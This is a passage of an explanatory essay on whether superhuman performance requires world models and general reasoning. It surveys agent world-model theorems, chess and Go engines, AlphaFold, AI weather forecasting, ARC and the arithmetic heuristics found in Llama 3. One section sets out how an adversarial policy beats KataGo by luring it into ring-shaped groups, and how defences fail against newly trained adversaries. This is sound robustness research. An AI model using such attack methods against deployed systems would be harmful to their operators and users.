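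The best-known attempt is a theorem that Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published in 1970 under the title "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". A regulator is anything that keeps a system under control, as a thermostat does with the temperature of a room. Richens, Abel and colleagues point out in *General agents contain world models* (2025) that the theorem proves much less than its title suggests. Under several strong assumptions, it shows that a regulator that minimizes uncertainty about its environment must follow a deterministic rule, which means it always responds to the same state in the same way. Conant and Ashby interpret this rule as a model because it assigns an action to each state.

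But the rule may assign the same action to every state. By this standard, a valve stuck open is a model of its boiler if leaving it open keeps the pressure as steady as possible. Nobody could use the valve to predict what the boiler will do next, so the theorem doesn't support premise 4.

### Why a general predictor can't be simple

Shane Legg's 2006 paper *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* proves a more informative result. In it, a predictor is a program that reads the start of an endless sequence of 0s and 1s and guesses the next digit. A predictor can learn a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. The complexity of a sequence is the length of the shortest program that generates it, and the complexity of a predictor is the length of the shortest program that makes the same predictions. Legg shows that a predictor able to learn every sequence of complexity up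 to $n$ must itself have a complexity of about $n$ or more, even with unlimited time, memory and data.

The proof starts with a program that runs a given predictor and outputs the opposite of each prediction. The predictor therefore gets every digit of the program's output wrong. The program is barely longer than the predictor, because it only adds an instruction to flip the answer. So every predictor fails on some sequence that is hardly more complex than itself, and a predictor that can learn every sequence up to complexity $n$ can't have a complexity much below $n$.

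Complexity only measures how much information a program contains, whatever the information is about, so this result doesn't prove that general prediction takes broad knowledge. Legg also describes a predictor that meets the requirement with a complexity only slightly above $n$. It runs every program up to length $n$ side by side and copies one whose output matches the sequence so far. Almost all its complexity comes from one stored number, the count of those programs that generate endless sequences. The predictor would be too slow to be practical, but it applies the same procedure to every subject and starts with no information about any of them.

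The theorem also requires success on every sequence up to the limit. Legg shows that some very simple predictors can learn arbitrarily complex sequences. For example, a program that always guesses 0 learns any sequence that ends in endless zeros, however complicated the beginning. The sequence that a given predictor fails to learn is an adversarial input built from the predictor's own code, unlike ordinary documents.

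### Agents that can pursue many goals

The 2025 theorem by Richens and colleagues covers acting as well as predicting. They prove that an agent competent at enough different goals must represent its surroundings. Such an agent therefore can't work the way the roboticist Rodney Brooks proposed in 1991, when he argued that the world is its own best model, so a machine could behave intelligently by reacting to its surroundings without representing them.

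The theorems assume an environment with a finite number of states and at least two actions. In each state $s$, taking action $a$ leads to state $s'$ with a fixed probability $P_{ss'}(a)$. The agent always knows which state it is in, and every state is reachable from every other. A world model here means a set of estimates of these probabilities with a known limit on their error. This is close to the meaning used so far, since anyone with the estimates could predict how the environment would respond to any series of actions.

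The simplest goals are to reach a certain state, or take a certain action there, either now, at the next step or eventually. A sequential goal is a list of these to achieve in order, and its depth $n$ is the number of items. A composite goal can be met by completing any one of several lists. For example, a maintenance robot might be told either to repair a machine through a series of steps or to find an engineer and report the fault, and a good robot chooses whichever is more likely to succeed.

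The agent's policy is the rule that chooses an action based on the goal and the history so far. The agent's failure rate $\delta$ limits how far it falls short of the best possible agent. If $\delta = 0.1$ and the best possible agent would achieve a goal 80 percent of the time, this agent must achieve it at least 72 percent of the time. The theorem assumes that this limit holds for every composite goal up to depth $n$, although the proof only uses a small family of them.

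Those goals work like bets. Suppose we want to know the probability that pulling a lever turns on a lamp. We give the agent a choice between two goals:

- Press the red button, then pull the lever 100 times and light the lamp at most $k$ times.
- Press the blue button, then pull the lever 100 times and light the lamp more than $k$ times.

The agent can't influence how often the lever works. It can only choose a button, then keep returning to the lever and pulling it. If $k$ is 0, blue is almost certain to win unless the lever hardly ever works. If $k$ is 100, red can't lose. As we raise $k$, a perfect agent switches from blue to red when $k$ reaches the median number of successes. If it switches at about 30, the lever works about 30 percent of the time. Repeating this for every combination of state, action and outcome recovers the whole model from the agent's choices alone.

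An imperfect agent may switch a little early or late. With $\delta = 0.1$, it can take the worse bet only if that bet would win at least 47 percent of the time. Richens and colleagues prove that the estimate $\hat P$ recovered from the policy satisfies

$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For a lever that works half the time and an agent with $\delta = 0.1$, the limit on the error is about 0.75 at depth 2, 0.11 at depth 50 and 0.03 at depth 500. The limit at depth 2 is useless, because a guess of 0.5 is never wrong by more than 0.5. Each pull uses two levels of depth and the button uses one, so a goal of depth 2 doesn't have room for even one pull.

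Depth can make up for a high failure rate. An agent with $\delta = 0.9$, which might succeed only a tenth as often as the best possible agent, would still reveal the lever's probability to within 0.10 if it maintained that rate at depth 500. But if the lever works once in a thousand pulls, the limit on the error at depth 500 with $\delta = 0.1$ is about 0.002, twice the true probability. The agent could then treat the outcome as impossible and still meet the theorem's requirements. An agent can therefore be highly competent without having learned what happens in rare cases, which the argument about translators depends on.

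Richens and colleagues also tested the extraction method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on 500 to 10,000 steps of random movement. With goals up to depth 50, the average error of the recovered probabilities fell from 0.157 for the least experienced agents to 0.034 for the most experienced. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption, but the method still worked because the agents did well on average. These agents had an explicit world model and used it to plan. The experiment therefore shows that the method can recover a model from an agent's choices, but not that agents trained without an explicit model develop one.

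### Agents that only need the next step

Richens and colleagues' second theorem is about what they call myopic agents, whose goals must all come true immediately after their first action. It shows that even an optimal myopic agent's policy puts no limit on any of the transition probabilities.

Suppose two buttons are equally likely to turn on a lamp. A myopic agent that has to light it is optimal whichever button it presses, whether the probability is 1 percent or 99 percent. If one button were better, the agent's choice would show which one, but not how likely either was to work. Longer goals reveal more because they make the agent compare the chances of different numbers of successes.

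The myopic agent may still have an excellent world model. The theorem only shows that it doesn't need one, and that nobody could recover one from its choices.

### Randomness, hidden states and partial competence

Two papers from 2026 relax the assumptions of the first theorem. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends it to agents that choose some of their actions at random. The failure rate must now be below one half, because an agent that tossed a coin to choose between the red and blue buttons would always have at least half the best possible chance of winning, even though nothing could be learned from its choices. The limit on the error is also looser. For the lever that works half the time, with $\delta = 0.1$ and a depth of about 500, it is roughly 0.05 instead of 0.03.

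Cifuentes also proves the result for agents that can't fully observe their environment. It holds even if every state looks the same and the agent never knows where it is, because an agent in this environment can win its bet by wandering at random after the first move. The goals have no deadline, so it will eventually reach the lever often enough. It only has to choose the right button to press first. If the goals referred to what the agent observes instead of the true states, an agent that always observed the same thing could be optimal without any information about the world.

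A third result requires much narrower competence. The original bets combine a huge number of possible sequences, since 30 successes in 100 pulls can come in many orders. Cifuentes shows that it is enough to consider choices between two sequences, such as a run of successes and a longer run of failures.

*World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) questions whether any real agent could be competent at all goals. It proves that if an agent is less than optimal and chooses its actions from the current state and goal alone, then for any failure rate below 1, there is a goal deep enough that the agent fails at a higher rate. This is plausible because small shortfalls compound. If an agent is 1 percent less likely than the best possible agent to succeed at each of 100 steps, it will complete all of them only about 37 percent as often.

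Their alternative is to certify a world model one transition at a time. They put a series of bets about a single transition to the agent, check its choices against the true probability, and accept the transition if the choices are consistent with a low failure rate. For certified transitions, the error is at most

$$\frac{1}{2(n+1)(1-2\delta)} + \frac{\delta}{1-2\delta}\,P(1-P)$$

With $P = 0.5$ and $\delta = 0.1$, this limit is about 0.04 at depth 50, compared with 0.11 from the earlier formula. But the second term doesn't shrink as the goals get deeper, so by depth 500 both limits are about 0.03. Certification also requires knowing the true probability or having a good estimate of it, so it can only check an agent's model of things the tester already understands.

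Lu and colleagues tried this in a maze of 625 cells, with an agent that planned using an incomplete model. The agent found near-optimal routes to a key and a door when they put these at certified transitions, but it behaved erratically and often got stuck in loops when they put a pen and paper at transitions that had failed certification. They make no claim about the model at uncertified transitions, because a bad choice there might reflect poor planning rather than poor information. Competence at one set of goals is therefore evidence of an accurate model of the transitions those goals test, but the rest of the model may be wrong.

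### Staying accurate when conditions change

The results so far assume that an agent acts on its environment over many steps, which a translation service or a program that classifies X-rays doesn't do. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) covers classification and other kinds of prediction, in which a system observes something and makes one decision that doesn't affect the world it is deciding about. The system has to cope with many changes in conditions instead of many goals.

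Suppose a program guesses from a patient's temperature whether they have flu. Flu causes fever, but records of who had flu and who had a fever don't generally show which causes the other. The direction matters when conditions change. If everyone takes a drug that removes fever, a normal temperature no longer counts against flu, and the program should guess from how common flu is. If fever caused flu, the drug would also prevent flu, and the program should stop diagnosing it. A program that made the best possible guess after every change of this kind would have to treat the two cases differently, so its guesses would show which causes the other.

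Richens and Everitt prove this in general. They consider changes that alter one or more variables without reference to the others, and random mixtures of such changes. If a system makes the best decision after every one of them, its decisions determine the full causal model of the variables that affect its score. If its decisions are slightly worse than the best, they determine an approximate model, whose error grows in proportion to the shortfall when the shortfall is small. The proof adjusts the mixtures until the best decision changes, much as the lever bets adjust $k$. The proof works for almost all environments, with exceptions that depend on finely tuned probabilities.

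The causal model can contain more information than the model recovered from an agent with many goals. Richens and colleagues note that an agent in a fixed environment can plan perfectly well without knowing which of two simultaneous variables causes the other. It needs to know this only if someone might intervene on one of them.

### Applying the theorems to a translator

The 2025 theorem requires competence at many goals with several steps, so it doesn't cover a service with one goal and one step. A translator, for example, is a bounded function from text to text, with no environment to steer. The 2024 theorem does cover one-step tasks, but it makes the very demanding assumption that the agent would make nearly the best choice after every possible change to the variables that matter. A translator may have to cope with new slang or a change in tenancy law, and scoring above human experts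 on today's documents doesn't show that it meets this assumption. None of the theorems refers to human performance. An agent can beat every human and still be far from the best possible, or match the best possible at a task that people also do perfectly.

However, the input to a translator can pose many different problems, and this may bring it closer to the 2025 theorem. This is an inference, since none of these papers proves anything about translation. Consider the following text:

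"Jane and Susan expected more than 30 of the 100 old parsnip seeds to sprout. Fred and George expected 30 or fewer. They were probably right."

As with the sentence about 221, the choice between *elles* and *ils* in French shows which side the translator took. If we replaced 30 with each number from 0 to 100 and found where the pronoun switched, we would have the translator's estimate of how many parsnip seeds sprout. This is the lever bet in another form. The translator answers in one step, but the text describes a hundred trials. We learn so little from the myopic agent because its goals only concern the next state, and a text can describe more than that. Cifuentes's proof also suggests that the many later steps aren't essential, since all its reasoning happens at the first choice.

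A translator that got all such sentences right would therefore contain recoverable information about seeds, and about anything else the sentences covered. But this test has the same limitations as the one about 221. Ordinary documents rarely contain such sentences, and the right pronoun depends on what the writer believed.

Forecasting services come closer to meeting the assumption because people ask them directly about what will happen. If a service could accurately answer any question about how likely an action was to have a given result, its answers would be transition probabilities, and nobody would need a theorem to extract them. But a service that answers only questions about elections hasn't shown that it can predict anything else.

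### Recovering a model and using one

Even where the theorems apply, they don't show how the system works. Richens and colleagues prove that a world model is encoded in the agent's policy, but they say explicitly that this doesn't show the agent uses the model to plan. Their method treats the policy as a black box, and it can miss a model that is there, since an agent with accurate information may plan badly and make poor choices. Researchers who probe the network's activations might still find that information.

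In a small environment, a lookup table can meet the requirements of the proof. The test environment had 20 states and 5 actions, which made 2,000 combinations of state, action and outcome. With about 50 bets on each, a table of the correct first moves needs about 100,000 entries. Another 400 entries can list the action to take in each state to reach any other state. An agent that followed this table would win its bets as often as the best possible agent, and the extraction method would recover an accurate model of the environment from its choices.

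The table contains the information, because whoever filled it in had to know the probabilities or find the right moves by trial and error. But the agent only looks up its next move. It never compares two probabilities or works out a consequence, so its success is no evidence of the reusable reasoning that premise 4 also requires. A table like this would be impossibly large for open-ended text, as the count of inputs showed, but the theorems on world models don't rule it out. They would give the same result for the table as for an agent that reasoned its way to every move.

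## Chess, Go, protein structure and weather: superhuman systems with narrow knowledge

Existing systems provide an empirical test of the argument, which theorems can't. The oldest of these systems play chess, and some of the founders of AI research expected that playing it well would require much more general cognition than it did.

In 1958 Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, who wrote some of the first AI programs, said that anyone who devised a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". Douglas Hofstadter guessed in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) that no program would ever beat everyone at chess while being only a chess player. He thought a program that good would be generally intelligent, and might turn down a game because it was bored with chess and preferred to discuss poetry.

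Hofstadter's guess applied the strong form of the argument about translators to chess. It was wrong, because IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 without being able to hold a conversation.

### How a chess program chooses a move

One of Deep Blue's two main parts was an evaluation function, which turns a position into a number. A simple one counts a pawn as one point, a knight as three and a queen as nine, then adjusts the total for things like an exposed king. Deep Blue's used about 8,000 features, which its makers tuned partly by hand with help from grandmasters. A program that used only an evaluation function would play badly, because a queen that the opponent is about to take still counts as nine points.

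The other part was search, which makes up for this by looking ahead:

1. The program lists its legal moves, the opponent's replies to each, its own replies to those, and so on to a chosen depth.
2. It evaluates the positions at the end of each line.
3. It works backwards, assuming that each side will pick whatever is best for itself.
4. It plays the move with the best result under that assumption.

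A typical chess position has about 30 legal moves, so looking ten moves ahead (five for each side) means about $30^{10}$, or $5.9 \times 10^{14}$, final positions. Deep Blue could examine up to 200 million positions a second, so examining them all would have taken 34 days. But a program can abandon a move as soon as it finds one reply that makes the move worse than an alternative it has already checked. If it examines the best moves first, it needs to examine only about $2 \times 30^5$, or 49 million, positions, which would have taken Deep Blue a quarter of a second. This search requires no information about the world outside the board.

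DeepMind's AlphaZero (2017) kept the search but replaced the handmade evaluation with a neural network, which outputs a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of who will win. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes how this kind of network is trained in KataGo, a Go program with the same design. The program plays games against itself, using the network to decide which lines to search. Its developers then train the network to predict which moves the search preferred and who won. Search plays better than the network alone, so learning to imitate the search makes the network stronger, which makes the next round of search stronger too.

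DeepMind used the same procedure to produce superhuman players of chess, Go and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess), but it trained a separate network for each game, and the chess network was useless at Go. A general learning method can therefore produce a system with narrow knowledge.

Among current engines, Stockfish 16 searches much as Deep Blue did but evaluates positions with a small, fast neural network that learned from an earlier version of Stockfish. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source project, is modeled on AlphaZero.

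### Grandmaster strength without search

Search might count as a kind of reusable reasoning, because the same four steps work in any chess position and in draughts too. So chess programs could still support the half of premise 4 about reasoning, even though their knowledge covers only one game. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang et al., 2024) tested how well a program can play without searching.

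"Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search" describes a transformer, the type of network used in language models, trained to predict how the chess engine Stockfish 16 scores moves. The training positions came from 10 million games that people had played on the website Lichess. Stockfish spent a twentieth of a second on each legal move in every position, producing 15.3 billion scores, which would have taken a single processor about 24 years. The largest version of the network had 270 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. To choose a move, the program uses the network to score each legal move and plays the one with the highest score, without generating the opponent's reply.

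In fast games against people on Lichess, this program reached a rating of 2895, which is grandmaster level. Against other programs it reached only 2299. To explain the gap, Ruoss and colleagues suggest that the two groups' ratings may not be comparable, that people resign lost positions while programs play on, and that programs may exploit its occasional tactical mistakes more effectively. The rated program also included two additions to the network. The network receives only the current position, so it can't detect when a position is about to occur for the third time, which makes the game a draw. The team added a rule to handle this. In easily won positions, the network sometimes switched between winning plans without finishing any of them, so the team let Stockfish choose among the network's top moves.

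Memorisation doesn't explain the results. The network found the whole winning sequence in 95.4 percent of 10,000 chess puzzles, though only 1.33 percent of the starting positions had appeared in its training data. If it works like the network in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), by the team behind Leela Chess Zero, it responds to exact details of a position rather than relying on a vague resemblance to old ones. That network advances a pawn to trap a white rook if there is a white pawn on the square behind the rook, but not if the white pawn is missing.

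Removing the explicit search proves that the finished player doesn't need a programmed one, but it doesn't rule out reasoning, because the network could be doing something like a search inside its layers. Producing the 15.3 billion scores still required a program that searches, and Ruoss and colleagues think a network trained this way is unlikely to become much better than the program it copies. Stockfish, with the same twentieth of a second per move, solved 99.8 percent of the puzzles.

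### The shape that Go programs miss

Go programs are even further ahead of people than the searchless chess player is, which makes their mistakes more informative. In Go, players take turns placing stones on a grid and capture a connected group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it.

Wang and colleagues attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. They trained an adversary program by having it play against a fixed copy of KataGo and learn only from its own side of the games. The adversary could query KataGo's network but had no access to its parameters. Training the adversary took about 14 percent of the computing power used to train KataGo.

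The adversary won all 1,000 games when KataGo played without search. It won 97.3 percent when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, a level at which Wang and colleagues estimate KataGo is much stronger than any human. When KataGo searched ten million positions per move, which can take over an hour on a good home computer, the adversary still won 72 percent of 50 games.

The program trained to beat KataGo isn't good at Go, and amateurs beat it. It wins by luring KataGo into building a large ring of stones around a small enemy group, then surrounding the ring and capturing it. KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning typically stays above 99 percent for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned the method from the game records and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in more than 90 percent of games without a computer's help.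 He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, a very large advantage.

KataGo's developer responded by adding positions with rings to its training. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence and two of their own. In one, an adversary learned a new attack in each of nine rounds and KataGo learned to resist it. In the other, they built a new Go program around a vision transformer, in case the flaw came from KataGo's convolutional network, a type that builds up its analysis from small neighbourhoods of the board. All three defences worked well or fairly well against the old adversary but failed against a newly trained one.

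| Defence | Positions searched per move | Win rate of the best new adversary at that setting |
|---|---|---|
| Extra training on ring positions | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

Tseng and colleagues conclude that the programs fail to represent a feature, the ring, that amateurs learn easily. The evidence is a little more mixed, because Wang and colleagues found a few places in one of KataGo's later layers where the activations differed clearly between a position with a ring and one in which moving a single stone had broken it. So the network's activations do reflect something about rings. But the network seems to lack a rule that works for all of them, because the new attacks mostly changed the size of the ring or the stones inside it, differences that barely matter to a person.

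KataGo's developer suggested that the convolutional network learned a local method for judging whether a group is safe, and that this method breaks down on larger groups. The transformer's failure shows that convolution isn't necessary for the problem to occur, but a transformer could also learn a faulty local method. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play is the cause, since training a program only against copies of itself does little to make it explore strange positions.

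A human player can check a group of any shape by tracing its stones and counting the empty points around them. KataGo beats every human without having reliably learned this, because ordinary opponents rarely build the ring-shaped groups on which it fails. Rings are tail cases in the sense of premise 2, so KataGo is a real system that beats experts on average but fails tail cases that beginners could handle.

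### Predicting proteins from their relatives

Predicting a protein's structure is a scientific problem, so it might seem to require deeper knowledge than invented games like chess and Go. A protein is a chain of amino acids, of which there are 20 common kinds, and it folds into a shape that largely determines what it does. Biologists spent about 50 years trying to predict the shape from the order of the amino acids. Simulating the forces between the atoms was too slow and inaccurate for most proteins.

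*Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes DeepMind's AlphaFold 2. The system takes three inputs: the protein's amino acid sequence, an alignment (a table that lines up the sequence with those of related proteins from other organisms), and the known structures of a few related proteins, if there are any. It outputs a position in space for every atom except the hydrogens, with an estimate of how reliable each part of the prediction is.

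The alignment matters so much because of how proteins evolve. Two amino acids far apart in the chain may touch once it has folded. If a mutation makes one bigger, the protein may keep working only if the other gets smaller. *Starting at Go* explains that amino acids in contact therefore tend to change together over millions of years. A program that finds two positions changing together across hundreds of species can guess that they touch without calculating any forces.

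AlphaFold's big success came in 2020 at CASP14, a contest in which groups predict protein structures that laboratories have determined but not yet published. Its median error for the protein's backbone, leaving out the worst-fitting 5 percent of each protein, was 0.96 ångströms, compared with 2.8 for the next best method. A carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide. *Assessment of prediction methods for protein structures determined by NMR in CASP14*, by researchers outside DeepMind, puts the typical error at about 1.5 ångströms. Nobody can work out a fold by looking at a sequence, so AlphaFold's competitors were other research groups and the software they had built.

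It is unclear whether AlphaFold learned the physics of folding or learned to read the evolutionary record. Jumper and colleagues built some geometry into the network but no formula for hydrogen bonds, and they report that it places those bonds well. But its accuracy drops substantially when the alignment of related sequences contains fewer than about 30, even though the physics of a protein doesn't depend on how many relatives it has.

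Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025), in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, tested this more directly, using AlphaFold 3 and three similar models that predict a protein together with a small molecule attached to it. One of their test cases was ATP, a molecule that carries energy in cells, and a human protein that binds it. ATP has a strong negative charge, and positively charged amino acids help hold it in a pocket of the protein. The researchers replaced all 11 amino acids whose side chains touched it, in three different ways:

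- With glycine, which has almost no side chain, so that most of what held the ATP was gone.
- With phenylalanine, which is bulky enough to fill the pocket.
- With amino acids as unlike the originals as possible in size and polarity.

All four models still predicted that ATP would bind the same way in the glycine version. When phenylalanine filled the pocket, some predictions shifted, but two models still placed the ATP entirely inside it, and several predictions had overlapping atoms.

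Masters and colleagues also ran physics simulations, in which the ATP was bound 61 percent of the time in the original protein, 42 percent in the glycine version, and never in the other two. The glycine predictions are more defensible than they look because some binding survives, and the other two tests are much stronger evidence against the models. Across 285 pairs of proteins and small molecules, AlphaFold 3 also kept the small molecule in the same place in more than half of the cases it had originally got right, whichever replacement the researchers made.

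This is probably because a database search still finds the same relatives after 11 changes, so the alignment and the known structures are the same as before. The models' predictions do depend somewhat on physics. When the researchers replaced ATP's negative charges with positive ones, which the pocket should repel, AlphaFold 3 and one other model eventually moved the molecule partly out of the pocket.

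More drastic changes to whole proteins gave similar results. In *Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance*, Feldman, Brogi and Skolnick (2026) replaced 40 percent of the amino acids in a set of proteins, choosing substitutions to be as disruptive as possible. For single-chain proteins, AlphaFold 3 still predicted the same overall fold on average. They compared its predictions with each other, not with laboratory structures of the altered proteins, so the result shows how little the predictions changed, not how wrong they were. The predictions of ESMFold, which doesn't use alignments, changed much more.

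In the preprint *AlphaInterp*, Feldman and Skolnick (2026) removed AlphaFold 3's alignments altogether. Its average score fell from 0.94 to 0.54, where 1 is a perfect match to the real structure. They could read some information about distances and contacts from the model's activations, but they think it works much like an advanced system for recognising known folds.

AlphaFold uses a source of information other than physics that works very well for natural proteins and badly for altered ones. Before AlphaFold, it would have seemed safe to assume that only physics could predict protein structure. Premise 4 rests on a similar assumption, that only a world model and reasoning could accomplish the task.

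### Weather, and storms outside the record

Weather forecasting is a useful comparison because physics-based models already work very well. Forecasting centres divide the atmosphere into a grid and solve equations for how air, heat and moisture move through it. DeepMind's GraphCast, which Remi Lam and colleagues presented in *Science* in 2023, forecasts the weather without solving these equations. It takes the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago, predicts the state six hours ahead, and uses that prediction as input for the next step. Forty such steps make a ten-day forecast, which takes less than a minute on one specialised chip.

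GraphCast learned to forecast from about four decades of reconstructed weather data. It beat the leading physics-based forecast, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, on about 90 percent of 1,380 combinations of variable, altitude and forecast length. Human forecasters depend on physics-based systems, so beating the best one is a reasonable stand-in for superhuman performance. GraphCast clearly has a world model, but it covers only weather and fits in about 37 million parameters.

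In 2025, Y. Qiang Sun, Pedram Hassanzadeh and colleagues published a test in *PNAS* of whether such models can forecast storms stronger than any in their training data. They retrained FourCastNet, another AI weather model, after removing every tropical cyclone of category 3 or above from its data. When they gave it the early stages of category 5 storms, the strongest class, it consistently predicted much weaker storms than those that formed. When they removed the strong cyclones in only one ocean basin from the data, the model could forecast category 5 storms there with some skill, apparently because it had learned from strong storms elsewhere.

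So the model could transfer what it had learned from one ocean to another, but not from moderate storms to extreme ones. A physics-based model has less trouble with extreme storms because it uses the same equations for them as for moderate ones. Tests on unmodified AI models gave similar results. In another 2025 study, Zhongwei Zhang and colleagues found that the physics-based European forecast predicted record-breaking heat, cold and wind better than the AI models did, although the AI models often did better on average.

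### Conditions for narrow skill

These successes depend on three conditions, and the most important for the argument about translators is a closed input. A chessboard has 64 squares, a protein sequence uses a small alphabet, and a weather model receives a fixed list of measurements. None of these inputs can be about tenancy law, so the argument's first premise doesn't hold for any of these systems. They refute the general claim that superhuman performance at a hard intellectual task requires general cognition, but not a claim restricted to tasks like translation.

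Performance on these tasks is also easy to score exactly. The rules of a game determine who has won, a predicted protein structure can be compared with one measured in a laboratory, and today's forecast can be checked against tomorrow's measurements. In *World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World*, Yang (2026) argues that AI agents have become superhuman where trying something and learning the result takes few resources, but not where it takes many, as in robotics or laboratory science. Yang's examples of success include language models that win medals in mathematics and programming contests. Those models have very broad knowledge, so easy scoring can help explain why a system became superhuman, but it doesn't make the system's knowledge narrow.

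The last condition is that data or simulation covers the space of inputs. Self-play can produce as many games as a developer can pay to run. Evolution has in effect run billions of experiments on proteins, and weather archives contain decades of ordinary days. The systems failed where coverage was thin or absent, on rings of stones that self-play rarely produced, proteins altered in ways evolution would have eliminated, and storms missing from the archive.

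Translation has plenty of data, but it lacks a closed input and an exact score. Political forecasting has an exact score once the event has happened, but it has no simulator, and history can't be rerun to produce more examples.

### Buying skill

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet argues that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can reach any level of skill with unlimited training data or built-in knowledge. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it started with and how much experience it had.

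Deep Blue's skill came largely from knowledge its makers built in, whereas AlphaZero learned by playing about 44 million games of chess. A person who played ten games a day for 60 years would play about 1/200 as many. On Chollet's view, a human who becomes a grandmaster in a decade has shown far more intelligence than AlphaZero, even though AlphaZero would win every match.

But training data or built-in knowledge can produce this skill only if it covers the cases that matter, and in Go, even unlimited self-play can leave gaps. For an open-ended range of subjects, covering the rare cases may require so much data that a system trained on it acquires broad knowledge. Chollet's argument is therefore a stronger objection to inferring intelligence from skill than to inferring broad knowledge from skill.

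Chollet also designed a test, called ARC, on which more training data would not easily produce more skill. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids in which some rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The rule differs from puzzle to puzzle, so memorised answers shouldn't help.

In 2025, some very small networks did surprisingly well on these puzzles. Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau's Tiny Recursive Model, from the paper *Less is More*, has 7 million parameters, less than one thirtieth as many as the searchless chess network. It drafts an answer, then revises it by passing it through the same network repeatedly. It solved 45 percent of the evaluation puzzles in the original collection and 8 percent in a harder second version. It scored higher than many large language models of the time, even though it had never been trained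 on ordinary text.

This skill was narrow. The network trained on many altered copies of the puzzles, including the evaluation puzzles' worked examples but not the answers to the evaluation puzzles themselves. It also learned a separate label for each puzzle, so it couldn't start on a new one without more training. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, examined a similar but larger network, the Hierarchical Reasoning Model. That network kept most of its score when it trained only on the evaluation puzzles' own examples, so little of the score depended on rules learned from other puzzles.

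General models have since scored much higher on the original puzzles. The ARC Prize Foundation's "Claude Opus 5" (July 2026) reported a verified score of 97.5 percent for that model, though on a different set of puzzles from the 45 percent result. This suggests that breadth helps when every item follows a new rule, but it doesn't prove that breadth is necessary. Chollet published hundreds of ARC puzzles in 2019, and developers of large models have had years to train on those and similar ones, so some of this skill may also come from training on such puzzles.

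## Collections of heuristics and unified reasoning inside trained networks

The chess network that plays without search can't have memorised its answers, because most of the positions it solves are new to it. But a network might do something between memorising and reasoning by using a bag of heuristics, meaning many local rules that are each right on a limited set of inputs, with no single procedure behind them. A unified procedure instead applies the same steps to every input, as people do when they add a column of digits. The reasoning half of premise 4 assumes that a superhuman translator would need something closer to a unified procedure.

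A unified procedure and a bag of rules should fail differently. Errors in a unified procedure should be systematic. For example, a child who has learned column addition but forgets to carry gets every sum with a carry wrong and the rest right. A bag of rules fails wherever the relevant rules are missing or weak, so its mistakes look scattered, and a trivial change to the input can turn a right answer into a wrong one. A unified procedure should also transfer to new problems with the same structure, whereas a bag of rules needs extra rules for most of them.

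Researchers can also edit a network's activations while it runs. If many computations use one shared value, changing that value should change all their results consistently. If the network instead relies on a collection of heuristics, deleting one should harm performance only on the inputs that heuristic covers.

### Addition by overlapping rules

Arithmetic is a good place to look for a unified procedure, since schools teach one. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how four language models complete prompts such as "226 − 68 =", focusing on Meta's Llama 3 8B. While the model processed one calculation, they replaced a single component's activations with those from a different calculation, and counted the component as important if the answer shifted. The components they found this way accounted for 96 percent of the model's performance on such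 prompts. In the later layers, where the answer forms, the model needed only about 200 of each layer's neurons, or 1.5 percent.

Most of these neurons follow rules that a person can describe. One responds to subtractions whose answer is between 150 and 180 and raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Others respond when the first number is even. An automatic procedure matched 91 percent of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to at least one such rule.

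A simplified addition shows how rules like these can produce an exact answer. Suppose a network has to complete "226 + 68 =" and four invented rules apply:

- The sum is roughly between 270 and 300, so raise those numbers.
- The sum is roughly between 290 and 320, so raise those numbers.
- Both numbers are even, so raise the even numbers.
- One number ends in 6 and the other in 8, so raise the numbers ending in 4.

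| Possible answer | 270–300 | 290–320 | Even | Ends in 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 284 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 293 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 294 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 296 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 304 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

The right answer, 294, gets the most support, although no rule worked it out and nothing carried a one.

Deleting neurons had roughly the effect we would expect if the model relied on a bag of heuristics. When Nikankin and colleagues removed all the neurons for one type of rule, accuracy on the calculations that rule applied to fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95 percent, and accuracy on other calculations fell less. Accuracy didn't collapse, partly because several other rules still supported each answer. Surprisingly, calculations that the model got wrong had more matching rules than those it got right, but those rules gave the correct answer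 slightly less total support.

The evidence that language models do arithmetic with a bag of heuristics has two weaknesses. Nikankin and colleagues chose the categories of heuristic by looking for patterns they could recognise, so they may have missed others. Llama 3 also receives any number up to 1,000 as a single token, not as the separate digits that column addition works on.

According to *Convergent Evolution* (2026), models that learn addition from scratch develop different methods depending on how the tokenizer splits numbers. If a number takes several tokens, the model has to work out remainders, and it comes to represent numbers as points on a circle. If each number is one token, the model can develop any of several methods, depending partly on the training algorithm.

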